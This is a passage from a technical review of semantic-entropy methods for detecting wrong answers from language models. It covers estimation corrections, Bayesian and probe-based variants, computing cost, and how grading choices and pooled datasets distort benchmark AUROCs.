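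A powerful judge can make a comparison unfair if only one method uses it. In the main experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 clustered the answers for semantic entropy, while *P*(True) relied on the model under test. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 and *P*(True) 0.698. Nikitin and colleagues clustered with the much smaller DeBERTa and found the opposite order for Llama 2 70B, with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for *P*(True). The judge may not explain the reversal, because the experiments also graded answers differently and the 0.790 and 0.698 are averages over several models. Researchers could test the judge's effect by using the same outside model to cluster the answers in one test and check them directly in another.

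KLE's results are evidence that the model comparing the answers does not need to be able to answer the questions itself. KLE had a higher average than *P*(True) for both large models, even though its labels came from DeBERTa, which is far smaller than either model and was trained to compare sentences, not to recall facts.

But some equivalences depend on facts. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS p.Gly12Cys" are two notations for the same mutation, and "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name the same person. Without this information, a judge will put the answers in separate clusters, and the detector will overestimate the model's uncertainty. On specialised subjects, a judge may therefore need to recognise the field's vocabulary even if it cannot answer the question.

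## Estimating a spread of meanings from a few samples

Even with perfect clusters, the score is only an estimate, because ten answers reveal only part of the model's distribution. A good measure can therefore perform worse than a weaker one that is estimated more accurately. That seems to have happened in the function-calling test by Ye and colleagues, where semantic entropy performed worse than G-NLL with ten samples but matched it with 30 on requests that the available functions could satisfy.

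In the earlier example, a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so its true semantic entropy is 0.33. With ten samples, all of them agree about 35% of the time, and the score is then zero. In another 39% of cases the rarer meaning appears once, which gives the correct score of 0.33, and in the remaining 26% the score is 0.50 or more. The average score is 0.27. The chance of missing the rarer meaning is 59% with five samples, 12% with 20 and 4% with 30.

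With ten samples, the estimate also cannot exceed 2.30 nats, even though a model that spreads its answers evenly over 50 meanings has a true entropy of 3.91 nats.

On average the estimate is too low, because a meaning that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the sum. When the number of samples $N$ is much larger than the number of possible meanings $K$, the average shortfall is about $(K-1)/2N$ nats. Rare outcomes contribute more to the shortfall than their combined probability would lead one to expect. In a simulated example in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), 859 of 1,000 possible outcomes did not appear in the sample. They caused most of the underestimate, although their combined probability was under 5%.

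Underestimating every question's score by the same amount would not change how the questions rank. Random variation is a bigger problem, because the same question can score 0 on one set of samples and 0.50 on the next.

Using token probabilities does not remove the bias, because the 2024 formula rescales them to sum to 1 over the sampled meanings, which leaves no probability for unseen ones. The total before rescaling shows how much probability the sample missed. If the distinct answers in a sample have a combined probability of 0.6, the other 0.4 belongs to answers that were not sampled, though these may be different wordings of the same meanings.

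### Counting the meanings that never appeared

Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a few captured animals to estimate how many species live in an area. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their tools, the Good–Turing estimate, to sampled answers. If $n_1$ meanings appear exactly once among $N$ samples, the chance that the next answer has a new meaning is about $n_1/N$. The reasoning is that if each answer is set aside in turn, its meaning is missing from the remaining answers in $n_1$ of the $N$ cases.

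The observed meanings therefore cover about $1 - n_1/N$ of the probability. Dividing the number of observed meanings $K$ by this coverage gives an estimate of the total:

$$\hat K = \frac{K}{1 - n_1/N} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}.$$

The ten sotorasib answers form clusters of six, three and one, so the estimate is 3 / 0.9, or 3.33 meanings instead of 3. Dividing by 0.9 assumes that unseen meanings are about as common as the ones in the sample. If the missing 10% of probability were spread over 20 rare meanings, the true number would be 23.

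The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero. It also leaves the observed count unchanged when no meaning appears exactly once, so ten matching answers still count as one meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore use the larger of the Good–Turing count and a "soft" count, which comes from a graph of how strongly the answers entail one another. When every answer has a different meaning, they use the soft count alone.

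They then correct the entropy with a method that Chao and Shen developed for ecology. If $C$ is the estimated coverage and $\hat p_i$ is the share of samples in cluster $i$, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{C\hat p_i \ln (C\hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - C\hat p_i)^N}.$$

Multiplying by $C$ reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability $C\hat p_i$ appears in the sample. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare meanings that appeared, to account for similarly rare ones that did not. With the Good–Turing coverage of 0.9, the sotorasib entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

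To test the correction, McCabe and colleagues treated semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and measured how far estimates from ten samples fell from it. These are mean squared errors, averaged over five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Good–Turing coverage | Larger of the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
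| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| POTATO (questions with several right answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The correction does not improve every estimate. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the version with Good–Turing coverage gives these scores:

| Samples with the rarer meaning | Chance | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
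| 2 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The corrected average is 0.35, closer to the true 0.33 than the uncorrected 0.27. But the corrected scores vary more, and the typical (root mean squared) error rises from 0.22 to 0.26. McCabe and colleagues found a similar problem on three POTATO questions, where a very rare meaning appeared early and the correction greatly overestimated how much was missing.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing probability differently. They look for a value $m$ such that, if the unseen meanings had total probability $m$, a sample of the same size would miss a probability of $m$ on average. For clusters of six, three and one, assuming one unseen meaning, this gives about 8%, compared with 10% under Good–Turing. Across 72 simulated distributions, the method had low error whether or not the sample was large enough to include every outcome. They also note that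 no formula can give an unbiased estimate of entropy in general.

Better estimates of entropy have brought only modest gains in finding wrong answers. In tests on five language models, McCabe and Huang's method and four older corrections all had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy. These five methods differed by less than 0.001, and the soft count of meanings had a higher AUROC than any of them. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Unseen Mass* that the benefit depended on the number of samples. Their correction raised the average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69 with five samples but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.69 with ten, even though the corrected count of meanings was closer to the count from 100 samples. These small differences need caution, because they also report an AUROC of 0.65 with ten samples for discrete semantic entropy, which they define by the same formula as the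 uncorrected entropy that scored 0.70.

One reason for the small gains is that most of these corrections use only the sizes of the clusters. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so these corrections have at most 42 different inputs. They can rank those inputs differently than uncorrected entropy does. For example, a cluster of four with six single answers has the same uncorrected entropy as four pairs with two single answers, 1.75 nats, but the Good–Turing estimates of the number of meanings are 17.5 and 7.5. However, the corrections cannot separate two questions if each question's ten answers all fall in one cluster. That requires other information, such as degrees of entailment or token probabilities.

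Another option is to estimate an easier quantity, the chance that two sampled answers have the same meaning, $\sum_c P(c \mid x)^2$. The share of matching pairs in a sample estimates it without bias. For the sotorasib answers, 18 of the 45 pairs match, or 40%. The negative logarithm of this chance is the Rényi entropy with $\alpha = 2$. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, use this entropy over meanings, though they chose it to fit a method borrowed from quantum physics for adjusting sequence probabilities that seem unstable.

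### A Bayesian estimate

Two matching answers and ten matching answers both give an entropy estimate of zero, although ten are much stronger evidence that the true entropy is low. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) address this in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. They take a range of distributions over meanings that could have produced the sample and average their entropies, weighting each by the plausibility of its distribution.

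If there are $K$ possible meanings and meaning $j$ has appeared $c_j$ times, their belief about the probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha + c_1, \dots, \alpha + c_K$. The constant $\alpha$ acts as a small number of imaginary answers for each meaning. The expected entropy is then

$$\mathrm{E}[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1),$$

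where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46, and ten give 0.25. The estimate falls as evidence of agreement builds up.

Token probabilities narrow the belief further. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings combined, so Ciosek and colleagues rule out any distribution that gives it less. If the matching answers have a combined probability of 0.95, the entropy in the two-meaning example cannot exceed 0.20. Even one answer is therefore informative, and two questions can receive different scores even when all the samples for each question agree.

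In practice, nobody knows how many meanings a question allows. Ciosek and colleagues learned the typical range from 200 questions per dataset, with 100 sampled answers each, and averaged over the possible numbers of meanings. This step doesn't require answers to be labeled right or wrong. The program can also keep sampling until the posterior variance of the entropy is small enough, so harder questions get more samples.

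On average, the method needed 41% fewer samples to match the AUROC of the earlier estimators, or about six answers instead of ten. The table shows results with a fixed number of samples, averaged over three models and four datasets:

| Estimator | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Weighted, without length normalisation | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Weighted, with length normalisation | 0.68 | 0.77 |
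| Bayesian | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The lead over discrete semantic entropy shrinks from 0.07 with two samples to less than 0.02 with five. Ciosek and colleagues say the limits from token probabilities are essential to their results. Used this way, token probabilities help estimate how probable each meaning is without adding wording entropy to the score, so they are compatible with measuring uncertainty over meanings.

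### Temperature and deliberate variety

Sampling at a higher temperature makes rare meanings easier to find, but it also changes the distribution that the samples come from. If two single-token answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the effects are:

| Temperature | Probability of the rarer answer | Semantic entropy | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.07 | 88% |
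| 1 | 10% | 0.33 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 0.48 | 13% |

Kuhn and colleagues (2023) got their best results at a sampling temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used 1. These choices are hard to compare because the 2023 formula gave rare clusters too much weight, and a low temperature may have helped by keeping unusual answers out of the sample.

A temperature of 1 has since become a convention. Ciosek and colleagues kept it because generating answers took too many resources for them to test other temperatures. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the temperature, since too much variety inflates entropy and too little can hide real inconsistency.

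Other sampling settings can matter as much. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the top 0.9 of the probability. In the example above, the more likely answer would fill that share by itself, so the other answer would never appear, however many samples the program drew. McCabe and colleagues used no such cutoff.

Aichberger and colleagues searched for different meanings deliberately instead of relying on chance. Their method starts from one answer and ranks possible token replacements by three scores. The first two, computed with the entailment model, measure how much the original token contributes to the meaning and how strongly a replacement would push the answer towards a contradiction. The third is the probability that the language model gives the replacement. In the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" keeps the meaning,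 but changing "Einstein" to "Schweitzer" does not. The program makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards everything after it and has the language model finish the sentence.

Forced replacements would make rare meanings look common, so each new answer needs a smaller weight, a method called *importance sampling*. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, the weight is the probability of the token that the program forced. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second answer would get a weight of 0.1. If the first has a weight of 1 and the program rescales both weights to sum to 1, the entropy after two answers is 0.30, close to the true 0.33.

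On CoQA, the method found 19% more meaning clusters than ordinary sampling after two answers and 74% more after ten. The table gives AUROCs for ten answers, averaged over four OPT models and using the corrected entropy formula throughout. Diverse beam search is an older method that encourages variety in wording:

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | Diverse beam search | Deliberate replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
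| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| CoQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Deliberate replacement helped a lot on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences. On CoQA, finding 74% more clusters made no difference to the average AUROC. The extra meanings may have been rare and appeared about as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

### Probing hidden states

Sampling can also take place in advance. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden state while it produces a single answer. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state $h$ at one layer during a greedy answer. They then drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, calculated discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, with a threshold that kept the scores within each group as similar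 as possible. The classifier is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{high semantic entropy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. It never needs to know which answers are right.

For short answers, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They did almost as well when given the hidden state from before the model wrote anything. Some of the highest AUROCs came from BioASQ, where a probe could do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

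To check that the probes were not relying only on such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues paired each TriviaQA question with a passage containing the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

Kossen and colleagues then used the entropy probes to predict wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On datasets included in the training data, neither type was consistently better. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the difference in AUROC ranged from 0.02 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.03 in favour of the entropy probes. On datasets not in the training data, the entropy probes did better in all six combinations, by 0.02 to 0.11. Semantic entropy computed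 from ten samples still did better than either type of probe.

Their explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so its hidden states are likely to encode it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. They support this with the finding that probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn clues specific to one dataset, such as which subjects the model knows poorly.

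The results suggest that information about how much an answer's meaning will vary is present before the model starts to write, as Nakkiran and colleagues also argued. The results do not show that the model uses this information. The information also may not be specific to meaning, because questions with high semantic entropy often have high sequence entropy too. Training a second set of probes on sequence entropy, and testing both sets on questions where the two measures disagree, would help to distinguish information about meaning from information about token sequences.

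Like semantic entropy itself, a probe trained on it misses errors that repeat in every sample. Probes trained on correctness can detect some of these errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for a probe of Llama 3.1 8B on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained probes for the same model averaged 0.87 on five question-answering datasets, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy. Such probes need labelled errors, and Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that they may lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

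### Computing cost

Kossen and colleagues estimate that sampling makes answering a question five to ten times as expensive. The table compares what the methods need beyond the answer that the user receives:

| Method | Extra answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Up to 90 entailment checks |
| Correction by McCabe and colleagues | 10 | Entailment scores for all 45 pairs, in both directions |
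| Bayesian estimate | About 6 on average | Token probabilities and sampled answers to set-up questions |
| Deliberate replacement | 9 | Token probabilities and control over individual tokens |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | Hidden states and ten sampled answers per training question |

Deliberately replacing a token reuses the part of the answer before it. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that this method took at least 15% less computation than ordinary sampling on TruthfulQA, 21% less on TriviaQA and 33% less on CoQA.

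The Bayesian method's set-up used 20,000 answers per model and dataset. The method saves about four answers per question, so it would take roughly 5,000 questions to save as many answers as the set-up used. Its adaptive version also has to check each answer before deciding whether to draw another, while ordinary sampling can produce all ten at once. The adaptive version may therefore use less computation but keep the user waiting longer.

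Kuhn and colleagues thought clustering added little computation, because their entailment model could compare two answers faster than the main model could generate one token. But the time clustering takes depends on the hardware. McCabe and Huang's language-model experiments took 30 to 35 hours on graphics processors, while clustering the answers on an ordinary processor took about three days. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of samples, so 100 answers could need 9,900 entailment checks.

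Once trained, probes avoid nearly all of this. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses them to check answers based on retrieved documents, reports a loss of precision of about 10%. But probes require access to the model's hidden states, which commercial providers rarely give. Users who receive only text can still use discrete semantic entropy and the corrections based on counting meanings.

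## How well the measures detect wrong answers in tests

In early tests, semantic entropy detected wrong answers to short factual questions better than token probabilities did. It ranked at the top in some later tests and near the bottom in others. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers graded the answers, calculated the scores and combined the datasets.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

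Kuhn and colleagues (2023) tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted an answer as right if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

These figures come from the 2023 formula, which gave rare meanings too much weight. Another result from the same paper does not depend on that formula. On TriviaQA, the sampled answers to a question had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered incorrectly and 1.89 when it answered correctly.

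Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used the corrected formula and tested 30 combinations of model and dataset. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five datasets covered trivia, questions from Google users, questions written about Wikipedia passages, biomedical questions and elementary arithmetic. Each model answered in a brief sentence, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference. These are the averages over all 30 combinations:

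| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| *P*(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised sequence entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Length-normalised sequence entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy but does not compare their meanings. For $N$ samples, where $T_s$ is the number of tokens in sample $s$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{T_s}\ln P(s \mid x).$$

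Both measures use the same samples and probabilities, so the gap of 0.099 between them is close to a direct test of the argument from paraphrase. Grouping the answers by meaning cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 31% to 21%.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *P*(True) in 2022. The model judges a proposed answer after seeing several of its own samples, so it can compare that answer with others it might have given. The trained classifier is the logistic regression on hidden states that Farquhar and colleagues used to argue against supervised detectors.

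Both studies are dated, because OPT and LLaMA 2 are several generations behind the models people use in late 2026. When Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy averaged only 0.55.

### Grading by word overlap

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need a label of right or wrong for every answer, often for thousands of them. Many have used ROUGE-L, a score that Chin-Yew Lin designed in 2004 for grading summaries. If $m$ is the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, then

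$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the reference}},$$

and ROUGE-L is usually their harmonic mean. An answer often counts as right if the score reaches 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ROUGE-L marks a correct answer wrong. A question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, so the precision is 1/12, the recall is 1 and the score is 0.15. With a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words scores at most $2/(n+1)$, so every answer of six or more words fails. ROUGE-L can also pass a wrong answer. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", half the words match and the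 answer passes with a score of 0.5.

Janiak and colleagues had three people grade each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B gave to questions from Google users. They then compared those grades with ROUGE-L and with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The precision and recall in their results imply these counts:

| Grader | Wrong answers marked wrong | Right answers marked wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
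| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| Judge model | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.736 | 0.957 |

Precision here is the share of answers marked wrong that were actually wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the grader caught. In the paper's figures, ROUGE-L has high recall and low precision. It caught nearly every wrong answer but also marked most of the right answers wrong. One passage in the paper contradicts these figures, describing ROUGE-L as precise but prone to missing errors.

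The researchers chose many of the 200 answers because the two graders disagreed on them, so both graders probably do better on ordinary answers. But the difference remains large on the full dataset of 3,610 questions. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers right and the judge model marked 39.0%.

To see how grading affects the comparison of detectors, Janiak and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned, on three question-answering datasets. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. The table gives average AUROCs for prompts without examples:

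| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised sequence entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it ranks answers in the same order as a length-normalised sequence probability. *EigenScore* measures how widely the model's hidden states vary across the samples.

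Counting tokens was the best detector in the table for both models when ROUGE-L graded the answers, but semantic entropy was the best for both when the judge model did. Semantic entropy led length-normalised sequence entropy by 0.143 for Llama and 0.079 for Mistral, which broadly agrees with the 2024 result. Its performance also changed less than that of most other measures when the grader changed.

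Janiak and colleagues highlight a 45.9% drop in AUROC for Mistral's perplexity on the questions from Google users. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, or 31.5% from its starting value. The 45.9% figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower value.

### When the score and the grader share a bias

A grader that makes random mistakes does little harm to a comparison. Santilli and colleagues show why by considering pairs that consist of one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grading mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, there are three possibilities for each pair:

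- Both labels are correct, with probability $ab$, and the detector orders the pair correctly with probability $A$, its true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the detector appears to succeed with probability $1-A$.
- The two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the detector appears to succeed half the time.

Adding these together and simplifying gives the AUROC that the researcher would measure:

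$$\hat A = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\big(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.8, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would appear to have AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.64. As long as the labels are better than chance, random labelling mistakes move every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the ranking unchanged.

The formula also shows that random mistakes cannot raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5. For Mistral, replacing the judge model with the less accurate ROUGE-L raised the AUROC of answer length from 0.644 to 0.908, so ROUGE-L's mistakes must be related to length.

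A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones perfectly, it marks 50 short answers right and the other 150 answers wrong, including all 100 long ones. When each answer marked wrong is paired with each answer marked right, the one marked wrong is long and the other short in two thirds of the pairs, and both are short in the rest. Counting those ties as half, the measured AUROC for length is 0.83 instead of 0.5.

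Janiak and colleagues produced a similar effect with real answers by repeating each answer's sentences. The repetition didn't change what the answers claimed, but the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on the questions from Google users rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words, like length, could be a source of shared bias, because they lower an answer's probability and also make it less likely to match the reference. A judge model can also introduce shared bias if a detector relies on the same model, because the two may then make related mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to cluster answers and GPT-4 to grade them. These are different models, but they come from one developer and performed much the same task, judging whether two texts agree, so some shared bias is possible there too.

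To find a fairer way to grade answers, Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. A prompted judge model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts for factual consistency, agreed best with the human labels. The recall part of ROUGE-L came next, when set to require every word of the reference to appear in the answer. This method does not penalise long answers, but a model could score well by listing several candidate answers.

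### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues also argue that length is a useful detector even with better grading. When the prompt contained five examples with very short answers, the average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama, the best length statistic was the standard deviation of the samples' lengths, which had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

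That comparison favours length, because it uses a different statistic for each model, chosen after the results were known. The standard deviation reached only 0.610 for Mistral. Without examples in the prompt, even the best length statistic scored 0.080 below semantic entropy for Llama and 0.067 below it for Mistral.

Some of the hallucinations that answer length detected may have been refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence declining to answer is much longer than the one-word answers in the prompt's examples. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions from Google users. Refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinations on that dataset, and about the same share on SQuAD. Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused far less often and length still detected its hallucinations fairly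 well.

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length ranked last among their eight uncertainty methods when judge models graded the answers. Their prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, so length could vary less in revealing ways than it would under a prompt that some answers follow and others ignore. Length seems to help mainly when a model has a usual format and departs from it on questions it cannot answer. A developer could use that pattern for one model and prompt, but would have no reason to expect it to hold for other models or prompts.

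### OpenHalDet

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, and semantic entropy did badly. For each of four instruction-tuned models, they generated one main answer per question and five samples at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini graded the main answers, and the comparison left out refusals. The table gives average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets:

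| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| SAR | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

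Among the five methods that use probabilities (the first five rows), semantic entropy came last for every model. Results were similar on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than perplexity on all seven datasets the researchers tried.

Self-evaluation is a version of *P*(True) that shows the model the proposed answer without the other samples. It was the best of the five for both Qwen3 models. This result is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that asking the model directly would become more competitive as models improved.

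The samples were not the main problem, since they contained information that this version of semantic entropy did not use. *SelfCheckGPT*, a 2023 method, checks each sentence of the main answer against the samples. The version in the table uses an entailment model to estimate the probability of a contradiction. In *OpenHalDet* it used the same five samples and the same entailment model, RoBERTa, as semantic entropy, but it averaged 0.67 over the four models, compared with 0.62 for semantic entropy. Even a simple comparison of the samples' wording did slightly better than semantic entropy.

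One reason may be how the benchmark weighted the samples. Farquhar and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens before combining them. *OpenHalDet* uses the log-probability of the whole sequence, so small differences per token add up over a long answer. Suppose five answers have five different meanings and log-probabilities of −20, −23, −25, −28 and −30. Weighting the answers equally gives an entropy of 1.61 nats, the maximum for five. Weighting them by sequence probability gives the first answer 95% of the weight and lowers the entropy to 0.23 nats, which would make the model look fairly certain even though all five answers differ in meaning.

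The weighting also adds a sequence's probability each time the same string appears, which gives common answers too much weight. Both effects push the score towards zero. On mathematics problems, where the models gave long answers because they wrote out their reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.52 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Multiple-choice questions may have caused further trouble for semantic entropy. Two of the eight datasets in the average are multiple-choice, and the prompt asks for the letter of the correct option. An entailment model has little basis for deciding whether "B" entails "C". For SelfCheckGPT, the benchmark replaces each letter with the option's text before testing for a contradiction, but its procedure for semantic entropy includes no such step.

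A comparison with the earlier study shows how much such choices can matter, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues, no examples | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Janiak and colleagues, five examples | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| *OpenHalDet* | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The two studies use the same model and draw questions from the same source, but they rank the two methods in opposite order. They differ in their prompts, number of samples, treatment of refusals and calculation of semantic entropy, and neither study varied these one at a time. *OpenHalDet* is good evidence that a plausible implementation of semantic entropy can do worse than perplexity, but it is weaker evidence about the measure that Farquhar and colleagues defined.

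### Reversed scores and pooled datasets

A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. A researcher can turn 0.4 into 0.6 by reversing the score, but only after looking at the correct labels, which someone using the detector would not have.

None of the 1,156 AUROCs that *OpenHalDet* reports for its four main models is below 0.5. Some of the test sets were so small that chance alone should have put a few weak detectors below that level. For example, the results for Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA are all multiples of 1/128, as they would be if the test had only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers. Most likely, the benchmark reversed a detector's scores whenever they gave an AUROC below 0.5. If so, its lowest figures are too high, and a detector with a reported AUROC of 0.59 on one dataset might have been wrong more often than it was right.

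*HalluScan* discloses that it reverses scores. It tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three datasets, which gave 600 answers. A program graded these by matching them against the datasets' answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.527 after reversal, which means it was 0.473 before. The model's own rating of its answer reached 0.688. The benchmark included no measures based on token probabilities, so it cannot show whether they do better than semantic entropy.

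The paper attributes this to small models agreeing on common misconceptions when they are wrong and varying their wording when they are right. But the results for individual datasets do not fit that explanation well. On TruthfulQA, which targets misconceptions, the unreversed AUROC was 0.55, slightly above chance. On the multiple-choice dataset ARC-Challenge, where only five of the 200 answers were wrong, it was 0.30.

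The overall figures also have the problem of combining datasets of very different difficulty. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of those from Google users and 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge. In about 87% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC, the two answers come from different datasets. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91, far above that of any detector. The overall AUROC therefore mostly measures whether a detector gives higher scores to harder datasets.

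The same problem affects *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mistral 7B on seven datasets of 800 to 1,000 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.544 and 0.517 for two measures of token uncertainty. A classifier trained on 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.81. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough and that combining many is essential.

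However, when Bera and colleagues trained and tested the classifier within one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on yes-or-no questions to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. Error rates varied from 27% to 85% between datasets. Given the published dataset sizes and error rates, a score based only on which dataset each question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on the combined datasets. Bera and colleagues rescaled each feature within each dataset, which removes some clues to the source but not necessarily all of them. Training on one dataset also leaves fewer examples to learn from, but the results within datasets are still a better guide to how well the classifier would work on a single kind of question.

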